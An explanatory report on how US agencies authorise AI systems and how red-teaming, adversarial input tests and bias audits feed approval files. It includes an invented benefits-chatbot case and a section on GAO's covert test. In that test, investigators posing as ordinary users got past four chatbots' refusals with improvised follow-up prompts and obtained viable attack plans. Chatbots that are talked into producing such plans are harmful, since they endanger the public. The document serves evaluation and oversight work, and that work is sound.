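# Adversarial testing and bias audits as evidence for government authorisation of AI systems

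## How governments authorise AI systems and where test results enter

Authorisation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a formal government decision that lets an agency use or buy the system, or lets a developer release it. Officials base the decision on an approval file, which usually contains test results, an assessment of the system's likely effects, a reviewer's comments and at least one signature. Much of the argument about these files concerns three kinds of test: red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave; adversarial input tests, which use inputs designed to make it fail; and bias audits, which compare how it treats different groups of people.

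In the US federal government, several officials approve an AI system, each for a different purpose and under different rules, so the phrase "approved for government use" could describe any of their decisions. A test that matters a great deal to one official may be irrelevant to another.

### Four decisions under one word

Agencies have long needed an authority to operate (ATO) before they switch on an information system, whether or not it contains AI. The ATO is a senior official's signed acceptance of the security risk of running the system. The rules come from Circular A-130 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies. An official deciding whether to grant an ATO looks at who can log in, where the data is stored and how quickly the operators fix security flaws, and treats a language model as one more component of the system.

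Much commercial AI reaches agencies as a cloud service, and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of such services. FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency. Every agency can reuse the file from a FedRAMP review, but each still signs its own ATO and, under the draft rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), must send the programme a copy of the letter. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people took a "FedRAMP authorization" for a blanket acceptance of risk across the whole government. Since 4 May 2026, a cloud service has instead held a FedRAMP "certification", and only an agency can authorise its use.

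Accepting AI risk is a separate decision that applies to a specific use of a system rather than to the system itself, because the same language model might draft press releases in one office and sort asylum claims in another. If an agency wants AI output to strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety, a named official must sign to accept the risks that remain after testing.

Eligibility for government purchase is another form of authorisation. GSA keeps a standing list of pre-negotiated contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, and in 2025 it also signed discount deals with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic under the name OneGov, as the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) now also requires vendors of language models to provide model cards (short descriptions of a model's training, uses and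 limits), benchmark scores and other documents, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

Permission to release or sell a model is the form of authorisation furthest removed from the agency that eventually uses it. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to release. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new process in the United States that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details remain confidential.

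A product can complete one of these steps without completing the others. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on FedRAMP's fast track for AI, and OpenAI had a OneGov deal. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the product had reached FedRAMP's Moderate level. A benefits agency that wants ChatGPT to help decide who gets a disability payment must still work through OMB's rules on AI use.

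### Memorandum M-25-21, step by step

Those rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It replaced a Biden-era memo, M-24-10, but kept more of it than the change of administration might suggest. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia. Agencies used to decide separately whether a use affected safety and whether it affected rights, but now make a single determination. One commentator in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* expected this to make agencies' work significantly easier. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies may skip its practices for high-impact AI.

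The first step is classification. A use counts as high-impact when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
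- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

OMB adds fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include traffic control, medical diagnosis, face recognition by police, fraud detection in public benefits and the screening of applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must say so in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, a post every agency must fill. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the finding at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of each finding.

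Whether a use of AI is high-impact depends mainly on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision, a term OMB does not define. OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But it also accepts, in a footnote, that AI used in a listed activity may not be high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. An official can therefore argue that a score is not a principal basis if staff read it alongside five other documents.

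Hiring is an example of this. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The footnote allows this reading. An agency that classes a tool as not high-impact does not have to do the testing required for high-impact tools.

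For uses that do qualify, OMB sets seven minimum practices. The agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment and prepare a plan to mitigate the risks;
2. complete an AI impact assessment;
3. monitor performance and harmful effects once the AI is running;
4. train and assess the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
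7. take feedback from end users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

OMB says tests should reflect expected real-world outcomes, but it names no method, sample size or pass mark, and does not list red-teaming or bias audits among the practices. It does list outputs that discriminate on a protected characteristic and deliberate manipulation of an AI by an outsider as sources of AI risk. An agency that runs a bias audit or an adversarial input test is therefore responding to a risk OMB has named, using a method the agency chose. Two agencies can follow the same instruction on testing and produce files with very little in common.

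Many agencies will never be able to inspect the models they buy, so OMB allows them either to query the service and observe its outputs or to give the vendor their evaluation data and get results back. Querying lets the agency run the tests itself, but testers see only what the interface returns, and the vendor may later replace the model. When the vendor runs the tests, the agency has to trust that the vendor used the version it is selling. Handing over the data also makes it harder to check whether the vendor has trained on it, a check OMB recommends elsewhere in the same memo.

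#### The impact assessment and the signature

Agencies collect the evidence in an AI impact assessment, which OMB requires to include seven items. First, the agency states the AI's purpose and the benefit it expects, with metrics or a qualitative analysis that compares it with existing processes. Second, it describes the data used to design, train, test and operate the AI, including, where applicable, what they contain about legally protected classes, and whether the data and model suit the purpose. Third, it sets out the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and any planned mitigation for harms such as unlawful discrimination. Fourth, it gives a schedule for reassessment and a procedure for reassessing after a significant modification. Fifth, it summarises the costs. The last two items are the results of an independent review and the signature of the person accepting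 the risk.

The reviewer is independent only in the sense that they must not have taken part in developing the AI; they still work for the agency. They identify concerns or gaps in the assessment, and their comments must reach the person who will sign. OMB does not require the reviewer to rerun a test, and the signer can go ahead despite the comments. But the comments create a written record, so the signer can hardly claim later that they didn't know about a gap the reviewer had identified.

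OMB wants authorisations signed at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages agencies to assign this to the official accountable for the mission the AI serves. One argument for this is that the head of a claims office knows better than a distant security chief how a wrong answer harms a claimant. But the head of the claims office also has a backlog to clear and a reason to want the tool running. The independent reviewer is the main check on that incentive before deployment.

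This signature accepts the risk of an AI use and does not replace the information system's ATO. OMB states in footnotes that the two processes are separate and that agencies must still meet the ATO requirements for AI systems. An approval file for high-impact AI should therefore contain two acceptances of risk, possibly from two people who have read different evidence.

#### Pilots and waivers

An agency can pilot high-impact AI with the public before completing the minimum practices. The pilot must be small and short, the Chief AI Officer must certify it, and the agency must track certifications centrally and let people opt in and out when possible. The agency should still apply the practices "where practicable". The exemption makes sense if pilots are meant to gather evidence that laboratory tests can't supply, but it also means that the first people to encounter a system may do so before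 testing is finished.

Waivers are harder to get, because a Chief AI Officer may waive a practice for a specific application only after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that it is still valid. The public gets a summary with the justification, so outside readers of an approval file can at least see why a test is missing.

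### What FedRAMP looks at

To obtain FedRAMP certification, the credential that AI vendors advertise, a provider must give the programme's reviewers a package of evidence. Under the rules now in force (FedRAMP, 2026), the package must include an overview of the cloud service, information on how the provider implements and checks each relevant security requirement, and a real or sample report of the kind the provider will later file to keep its certification. The rules sort services into four classes of assurance, from A (minimal) to D (significant). For Classes B to D, the provider must add an assessment that a recognised independent assessor completed within the previous three months. A Class A applicant can instead build on a recent outside audit, such as SOC 2 Type II, a common commercial security report.

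Providers can take the older route, Rev5, or the newer one, 20x. Rev5 requires them to document controls from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under 20x, they report against Key Security Indicators, which are statements of a security outcome that the provider backs with measurements. The seven indicators for Class A in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) cover staff training, the logging of changes, limits on network traffic, account management, passwordless log-in, incident response and the protection of information. The programme's guide, also titled *Key Security Indicators*, states that FedRAMP staff are "intentionally vague" about the activities they expect and that providers mostly pick their own numbers. None of the seven indicators concerns the accuracy or fairness of a model's answers.

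For AI services there is also a fast track. From 18 August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) gave priority to conversational AI for everyday use by federal workers if the service met five criteria:

- business features such as single sign-on and role-based access
- guarantees that customer data stay separate and protected
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
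- availability through the GSA schedule
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months

The criteria for moving ahead in the queue do not include red-team results or bias audits, though a reviewer might ask for them later. The 2026 rules are stronger evidence that authorisation does not require such results, because neither the required contents of the package nor the Class A indicators include a test of a model's outputs.

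An earlier FedRAMP plan for prioritising new technology would have evaluated AI services on pre-defined benchmarks. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) explains that the final version replaced the benchmarks with model cards. FedRAMP took the whole framework down in January 2025, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026).

For Class C on the Rev5 route, the 2026 rules require penetration testing by an independent team and, under the code CA-08 (02), "Red Team Exercises". Both are ordinary cybersecurity controls, though a reader could mistake the exercises for adversarial testing of an AI model. A team that breaks into a provider's network undetected has found an important weakness, but it may never have typed a question into the chatbot.

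### Red-teaming, adversarial input tests and bias audits

Specialists have been concerned for some time that "red team" means different things in cybersecurity and AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that a red-team exercise in cybersecurity is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs. Khlaaf worries that officials hear the term and assume AI red-teaming has the rigour of the mature discipline it was borrowed from.

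Officials also disagree about what counts as red-teaming. *AI Red Teaming*, which Spring and Bawa wrote for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party safety and security evaluation. That would exclude every exercise a developer runs on its own model, though many of these are also called red-teaming. For reading approval files, it is more useful to define red-teaming broadly, as a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find weaknesses before others do. It typically produces a list of failures with the conversations that led to them. The list shows that these failures can happen, but it is poor evidence of how often they happen, because the testers were trying to cause them.

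An adversarial input test is more mechanical. Testers feed the system inputs designed to cause errors or forbidden outputs, usually by an automated method, and count. The headline number is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted

Some testers count attack goals instead of attempts, so a goal counts as achieved if any of, say, ten tries works. The same system then scores much worse. The results also depend on the grader, which decides what counts as a successful attack and may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. A grader that counts fewer attacks as successful makes the system look safer.

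A bias audit checks whether outcomes or errors differ between groups of people. One common measure, the impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so 1 means parity. Another, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the trait sought whom the system wrongly flags. The impact ratio requires only a record of who was selected. The false positive rate also requires knowing who should have been flagged, which often costs more to establish.

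Researchers disagree about whether AI systems need their own testing process. Spring and Bawa argue that AI evaluation is a branch of ordinary software testing and that organisations should not build a parallel process for it. They write that software has always had safety risks, and cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaw led to several deaths in the 1980s. Their concern about wasted effort is reasonable, but a radiotherapy machine has one job, and its testers know what correct operation looks like. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has no such definition of correct operation until someone supplies one, and that assessors must therefore examine the risk separately for each intended use. M-25-21 is closer to Khlaaf's position in practice, since the agency tests and signs for a particular use. Adding a bias test to FedRAMP would not help much for the same reason,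 because the programme certifies a service before anyone knows what every agency will do with it.

### A chatbot's path through the decisions

Suppose a federal agency that pays a housing allowance wants a chatbot on its website. (The agency, the chatbot and all the numbers are invented.) The chatbot answers questions about the allowance and, at the end of the conversation, tells people whether they seem to qualify. It then gives those who do a link to the application form and shows the others a page about other programmes. A vendor has built it on a commercial language model that runs in the cloud.

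The agency doesn't control the release of the underlying model, which the developer put on the market a year ago, and has seen only the published summary of its tests. The contracting officer confirms that the vendor is on the GSA schedule and collects the model card and benchmark scores. The security staff read the FedRAMP package, check how the cloud service connects to the agency's own network, and recommend an ATO, which a senior official signs. The file now contains a penetration test and a lot of detail on encryption, but no evidence on whether the chatbot correctly answers people's questions about their rent.

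The AI process starts with classification. The chatbot controls who sees the form, and the ability to apply for critical federal services is on OMB's high-impact list, so the official in charge of the project accepts that the chatbot is high-impact. If the chatbot had only given out office hours, the official could have written to the Chief AI Officer to explain why it was not high-impact.

The agency cannot inspect the model, so it queries the finished service. Ten caseworkers and two security specialists spend two days trying to make the chatbot fail. They log 31 failures. In the worst, the chatbot invents a filing deadline that would have led a claimant to give up. Next, a script sends 500 attack messages designed to extract other people's details or a false promise of payment. A grading model marks 40 as successful, a rate of 8%. The vendor tightens the filter that screens incoming messages,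 and on a second run the rate falls to 2%.

For the bias audit, the analysts write 400 descriptions of households, half of them eligible, and put each to the chatbot in English and in Spanish. These are the results:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible households sent to the form | 190 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| Ineligible households sent to the form | 20 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Share of all households sent to the form | 52.5% | 50% |
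| Eligible households wrongly turned away | 5% | 12% |

The impact ratio is 50 ÷ 52.5, or about 0.95, which is close to equal. The false positive rate, counting a finding of ineligibility as a positive, is 5% in English and 12% in Spanish, so an eligible Spanish speaker is more than twice as likely to be rejected as an eligible English speaker. The chatbot also approves more ineligible people in Spanish, which partly offsets these wrongful rejections in the impact ratio. An approval file that reported only the impact ratio would be accurate but would not show the difference in wrongful rejections.

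Each piece of work leaves a different document behind, and the documents go to different people:

| Work done | Document | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests before release | Published summary, model card | Release; later, purchase |
| Penetration test of the cloud service | Assessor's report in the FedRAMP package | Authority to operate |
| Red-team exercise | List of failures with conversations | AI risk acceptance, through the mitigation plan |
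| Adversarial input test | Report with attack success rates, attack set and grader | AI risk acceptance; the security staff may want it for the ATO too |
| Bias audit | Comparison of outcomes and errors by language | AI risk acceptance, through the section on potential impacts |

The independent reviewer, a statistician from another office, reads the draft impact assessment and notices that the analysts ran the bias audit before the vendor tightened the filter. Nobody knows whether the new filter blocks more messages in Spanish. The reviewer raises this in a comment, the agency repeats the audit, and the vendor rewrites the Spanish instructions. The head of the allowance programme signs only after these steps, although the head could legally have signed on the day the comment arrived.

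### Four questions for any test result

Each test supports a different claim. The fall from 8% to 2% shows only that the new filter stops most of these 500 attacks. It is not evidence about the invented deadlines found in the red-team exercise, which occurred without an attacker. A penetration test supports a claim about intruders. If an official's summary says only "tested and found safe", the next reader cannot tell which of these claims was meant.

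An agency reading test results needs to know the test configuration, which is the exact model version, system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives the model), filters, tools and settings that the testers used. In the invented case, a small change of filter was enough to make the bias audit out of date. OMB calls a change a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Somebody has to notice the change before it can be assessed, which is difficult if the vendor updates the model without telling the agency.

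The strength of a test result as evidence depends on how the testers chose their inputs. Suppose they draw 300 conversations at random from real traffic and find no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p reaches about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is under about 1%, which still allows up to 2,000 harmful answers a year in a service with 200,000 conversations a year. This bound depends on random sampling and can't be calculated for a set of attacks that the testers made up, because a real attacker will keep trying attacks outside the set.

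How far an official can rely on a test also depends on who ran it. The agency's own staff know the claimants but may lack the skill to mount a serious attack. An outside team may have the skill but only a week of access. The vendor knows the system best, though it has a contract at stake. If the vendor tested the system on the agency's data at its own premises, the official should at least ask for the raw outputs and the version number of the system that produced them before signing the authorisation.

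## Red-team exercises with human testers

The people who plan a red-team exercise decide whom the testers will imitate, how long they will test, what they may access and what will count as a failure. A chatbot that passes under one plan may fail under another, so an official needs to read the plan before the list of findings.

### Planning an exercise

Planners start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm through the system, what that person wants, and what they know and can use. For a benefits chatbot, the person might be a fraudster after other people's records or an honest claimant who asks a muddled question and gets a wrong answer, though planners often leave out people like the claimant. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of red-team prompts for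 language models. They found that the practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook the context of use and the particular user. The researchers attribute this partly to red-teaming's origins in war-gaming and computer security, where a threat means a hostile actor.

The threat model should determine who does the testing. Security specialists can act as fraudsters, but caseworkers know which questions confuse claimants and can recognise a wrong answer about eligibility. Some developers use teams from several disciplines, though an expert told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that a developer may not do this for all of its models. Adding testers helps less if they all have the same training, because they will tend to try the same things.

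Planners then decide how much access to give testers. A tester with an ordinary account sees only the replies. One with more access may also be able to read the system prompt, switch off a filter or look at internal records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has a team with employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company aims to narrow the gap between what outside evaluators and its own staff understand about its systems. Deep access makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but the findings may not apply to the system as the agency uses it. If testers switch off a filter and the model then misbehaves, they have found a flaw in a version the agency may never run.

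The plan also needs a time limit and a written rule for what counts as a finding. "Gives a harmful answer" is too vague, because two testers could read the same conversation and log it differently. A caseworker can check a more specific rule, such as "States a deadline, amount or condition that differs from the programme's published rules". The rule should also cover duplicates, because a log of 31 failures could describe 31 separate flaws or one flaw that 31 people found.

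### From a failure to an entry in the approval file

After the exercise, someone has to address the failures it found. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) list four steps: track each issue, rank it by risk, mitigate it, and verify that the fix has not caused new problems. They regard an exercise without these steps as done for show.

Take the invented housing-allowance chatbot again, and the worst failure that its testers logged, a filing deadline that does not exist. In the approval file, the finding might look like this:

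| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Chatbot told a claimant about a filing deadline that does not exist |
| Test configuration | Model version, system prompt, filter and settings on the day of the test |
| Tester and access | Caseworker posing as a claimant, through the public web page |
| Rule broken | Deadline differs from the programme's published rules |
| Reproduced | 6 of 20 repeats of the same conversation |
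| Severity | High: a claimant could lose the allowance, and no attack is needed |
| Repair | Vendor makes the chatbot take deadlines only from the published rules |
| Retest | 0 of 20 repeats; 1 of 40 reworded versions |
| Remaining risk | Occasional wrong deadline; the web page now shows the rules beside the chat |
| Decision | Head of the allowance programme accepts the remaining risk |

The severity rating combines how much harm the failure would do with how easily it would occur. This answer, which an ordinary claimant could get by accident, might get a higher rating than a more harmful one that only an expert could extract.

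The testers repeated the conversation because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Before the repair, 6 of 20 repeats (30%) failed. None of the 20 failed afterwards, but so few repeats can't rule out a sizeable failure rate. If the true rate were 14%, the testers would still see 20 clean repeats about 5% of the time. They also reworded the question, in case the repair only worked for the original phrasing, and one of the 40 new versions still produced a false deadline. The entry therefore records a smaller risk, which the signer can accept or refuse.

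A red-team exercise produces a list of findings with no pass mark. When GSA was preparing to evaluate the models Grok 3 and Grok 4, agency official Whitman told FedScoop that GSA approves model families based on whether they pass its evaluation sets, and that it would take the results to a safety board. Such a board can compare a score with a threshold, but to use red-team findings the same way, it would need a further rule, such as refusing any system with an unrepaired high-severity finding. Testers would then be under pressure over each severity rating, which is a reason to have someone other than the project's manager assign the ratings.

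### Crowdsourced exercises at the Defense Department

The US Defense Department has tried recruiting many more testers. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a bias bounty for about a month, starting in January 2024. A bounty pays people for the problems they report, and software companies have long used bounties to find security flaws. Members of the public looked for biased behaviour in open-source chatbots, and the office said it aimed to identify unknown risks in language models.

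The office announced in January 2025 that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had taken part in a later exercise on military medicine. They tested three popular language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency. The participants produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

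That is roughly four findings per participant, which is not a failure rate. The total would rise if the organisers recruited more people or accepted more duplicates. In a bounty, the total also depends on what the organisers pay for.

The medical exercise is more useful as a source of cases. Clinicians judged the models on tasks the department was considering, before it had put a system into use. The office planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors, so every later product could be tested for a problem, but only after someone, perhaps a single nurse, had noticed it.

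### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

GAO usually reviews government agencies, but its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers four commercial chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked how malicious users could exploit commercially available AI. GAO's investigators tested the chatbots in spring 2026, and GAO released the report on 18 November.

Experts helped GAO choose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO picked the four most-used chatbots and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The investigators ran the experiment once with each chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and GAO did not disclose which product gave which result.

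The threat model was a member of the public without special skills. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, describes undercover personas with individual subscriber accounts and limited knowledge of AI. The developers didn't know about the tests. GAO's investigators would stop when a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without finding any.

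All four chatbots produced such information in less than 12 hours. Each chatbot's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing a request, removing content or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO calls common. After the testing, one company suspended the covert account. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error caused the deletions.

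To judge whether the output was dangerous, GAO's investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, did their own research and visited locations. GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, which is a weaker claim than saying an attack would succeed. It did not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time, and the investigators found some errors in the material (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Associated Press).

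Because specialists checked the outputs, this is much stronger evidence than a tester's impression that an answer looked harmful. According to GAO, the information was not new, but the chatbots could assemble it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The claim about speed has less support, because all four tests used a chatbot and none included a similar person who had only a search engine.

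#### Three responses out of 325

GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. Its representatives said about a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said this was almost a display of the safeguards. But the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

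OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy expectations, Brinsa reports. When results are counted by goal, ChatGPT failed the only test it took. Both figures can be correct, because an attacker doesn't need most of the answers to be harmful. OpenAI compared single responses with its own policy, while GAO asked experts what a person could do with the information as a whole. GAO's question is closer to what an official needs to know for a decision about misuse, since someone can assemble a harmful plan from answers that each look acceptable alone.

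#### The companies' replies

In the replies journalists have quoted, no company denied that safeguards can fail. Mascaro reports that Anthropic accepted that persistent testers who lie about why they are asking can extract harmful material, and that it took the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results. Anthropic also said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can be defeated. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. All four companies said their products had improved since the tests.

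Google's point limits what an official can conclude about a product on sale in November, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. A new model may have lost the old weakness, kept it, or gained another. Only a retest of the new configuration, not a company's assurance, would settle that.

Anthropic's complaint that it cannot verify the findings reflects a problem with every exercise on dangerous topics. GAO shared findings with the companies on request, but it withheld the prompts and the most sensitive outputs from the public to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. A procurement official who wants to rely on the tests has to trust GAO's procedure, unless they have the clearance and time to see the underlying records.

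FedScoop reported that Anthropic also objected to comparing the models. Whatever its reasons, the test design does little to support such a comparison. GAO ran one test per chatbot, gave two of them a different task from the other two, and published the results under letters instead of product names. A difference between Platform A and Platform C could come from the product, the task or chance.

GAO's investigators used consumer accounts, starting on free tiers and later paying for Claude, Gemini and Grok subscriptions to get higher usage limits. An agency might buy the same model with a different system prompt, stricter filters and access limited to its staff. GAO's results would then be a good reason to test the agency's version for the same weakness, but would not show that the agency's version has it.

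### Finding a flaw and finding none

A single reproducible failure proves that the tested configuration can fail, regardless of how many good answers it gives elsewhere or whether the testers were representative of real users. An exercise without findings shows only that these testers did not produce a failure with the access and time they had.

In GAO's exercise, investigators began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but none worked on any of the four chatbots, as Brinsa recounts. Had the investigators stopped there, they could truthfully have reported that all four products had resisted published attacks. They then wrote follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers, and within hours all four chatbots had failed, revealing a weakness that the prewritten prompts had missed.

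How much comfort a blank result gives depends on how likely the testers were to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose an official thinks that there is an even chance that a system has a certain serious flaw. Let d be the probability that the team would find the flaw if it exists. After an exercise without findings, the probability that the flaw is there anyway is:

(1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

If a strong team that would find the flaw nine times out of ten finds nothing, the probability that the system has the flaw drops from 50% to about 9%. If a weak team that would find it three times out of ten finds nothing, the probability drops only to about 41%. Both teams would report the same result. Officials seldom know d, the chance that a team would find an existing flaw, so they have to judge it from the testers' skills, access and hours, which they cannot do if the file omits these details.

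An exercise with two separate groups of testers can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the 31 failures in the housing chatbot come from 23 distinct flaws. The caseworkers found 20 of these, and the security specialists found 9, including 6 (30%) of the caseworkers' 20. If the specialists also found 30% of all flaws, there are 30 in total, so about seven remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next.

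The method assumes that the groups work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find, and neither is quite true here. Some flaws are hard for everyone to find, which biases the estimate downward, while caseworkers and security specialists look for different things, which biases it upward. Even so, if the two lists overlap only a little, a third group would probably find more flaws.

### Who the testers are

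A chatbot may describe a group politely and still repeat a stereotype about it, and a tester from outside the group may not notice. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people who face a particular stereotype to do the testing in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*.

The researchers chose graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many employers and acquaintances treat as less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Because a degree looks like a reward for effort, outsiders can easily mistake this prejudice for a fair judgement of merit. A red team from a well-known technology company might well make this mistake, and few standard bias tests would include these graduates as a category.

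The researchers found 117 interested people through two online forums and selected 20. Applicants had to describe earlier bad experiences with the stereotype, so that each tester brought relevant knowledge. The researchers also screened applicants for signs of trauma, excluded seven and gave those seven information about counselling. Each tester received 38 dollars for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, in which they tried to get a language model to produce the stereotype. Before and after the session, the testers filled in questionnaires on mood, self-esteem, their view of their own group and their awareness of stigma.

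The testers turned their experience of discrimination into strategies for finding bias. Someone who has heard a prejudice expressed in a job interview knows when it comes up and the respectable words people use to express it. But the testers also experienced stress and negative thoughts about their own group, since their task was to get the system to produce insults about them. Many also felt more agency from protecting other people.

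All 20 testers belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study cannot show how many of their findings outsiders would have missed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that made a more direct comparison, in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. If outsiders alone grade the findings, an agency may therefore record a serious problem as minor and leave it unrepaired.

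Screening out people with signs of trauma was the responsible choice, but they may be among those a harmful answer would hurt most. An agency that recruits testers from the public it serves will face the same trade-off and should record whom it left out.

Professional background has a similar effect. In interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, practitioners' disciplines shaped whether they treated red-teaming as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. Testers who explore may find an unfamiliar problem without measuring how often it occurs, while those who sort can count only the harms already on their list. A team that works only in English, the language of most red-team prompt collections, could not have found that the housing chatbot turned away eligible Spanish speakers more often.

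### Whether exercises look at too little

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models. Military red teams challenged a plan before anyone carried it out, and the paper proposes that AI teams do the same throughout a system's life, from first idea to retirement. A red team at the start would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it would ask how staff might rely on the system too much, or how the system's parts might interact badly. By the time a company invites testers to attack a finished chatbot, it has already settled most of these questions.

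This criticism is serious for authorisation because an official approves a use of AI, and much of the harm in that use can arise outside the model. Suppose the housing chatbot correctly refers difficult cases to a human, but the agency has two people to answer 3,000 referrals a week. Testers won't discover that by typing messages into the chatbot. Or suppose caseworkers see the chatbot's verdict before they decide an appeal, and usually agree with it. That fault is in the agency's procedure, and a better model would only partly hide it.

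Defenders of the exercises can answer that people who improvise find faults that fixed tests miss. GAO's experience is good evidence for this, since the published prompts failed and the improvised ones worked. Government specialists with more access have had similar success. When OpenAI and Anthropic gave US and British government researchers access to their models, the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Fixed tests can check for these weaknesses now that the researchers have discovered them.

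The reply shows that human testers are worth paying for, but Majumdar and colleagues already agree that red-teaming is part of the solution. They object to where the testers look. Planners can meet some of this objection by widening the exercise. GAO tested whole products, including account suspensions, and so learned that one company acted only after the information had reached the user. The Defense Department had clinicians perform clinical tasks. An agency could go further and let a tester follow one case from the first question to the chatbot through to the letter the claimant receives, with the caseworkers and the appeal office taking part. That takes longer than two days of typing prompts and produces fewer findings per hour.

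## Automated adversarial input tests

A script can send a chatbot more messages overnight than ten caseworkers could write in a month, and it can resend them after every repair. But someone has to decide beforehand what the script will send and how it will detect a failure, and a poor choice on either point can make the system look safer or less safe than it is.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

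Researchers developed the basic methods on classifiers, which sort each input into one of several categories. They could make a classifier name a different object by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Small changes to a written record can have a similar effect. A fraud classifier might clear an application after someone moves a date by one day or rounds a declared income, although nothing important about the applicant has changed.

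Testers measure this weakness as accuracy under attack, the share of test items that the classifier still gets right after an attacker has altered each one within a set limit. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 records correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 320 of those. Its accuracy under attack is 620 out of 1,000, or 62%. A vendor could also say that the classifier resisted 66% of attacks, because 620 is 66% of 940, but that figure leaves out the 60 records the classifier got wrong before the attack.

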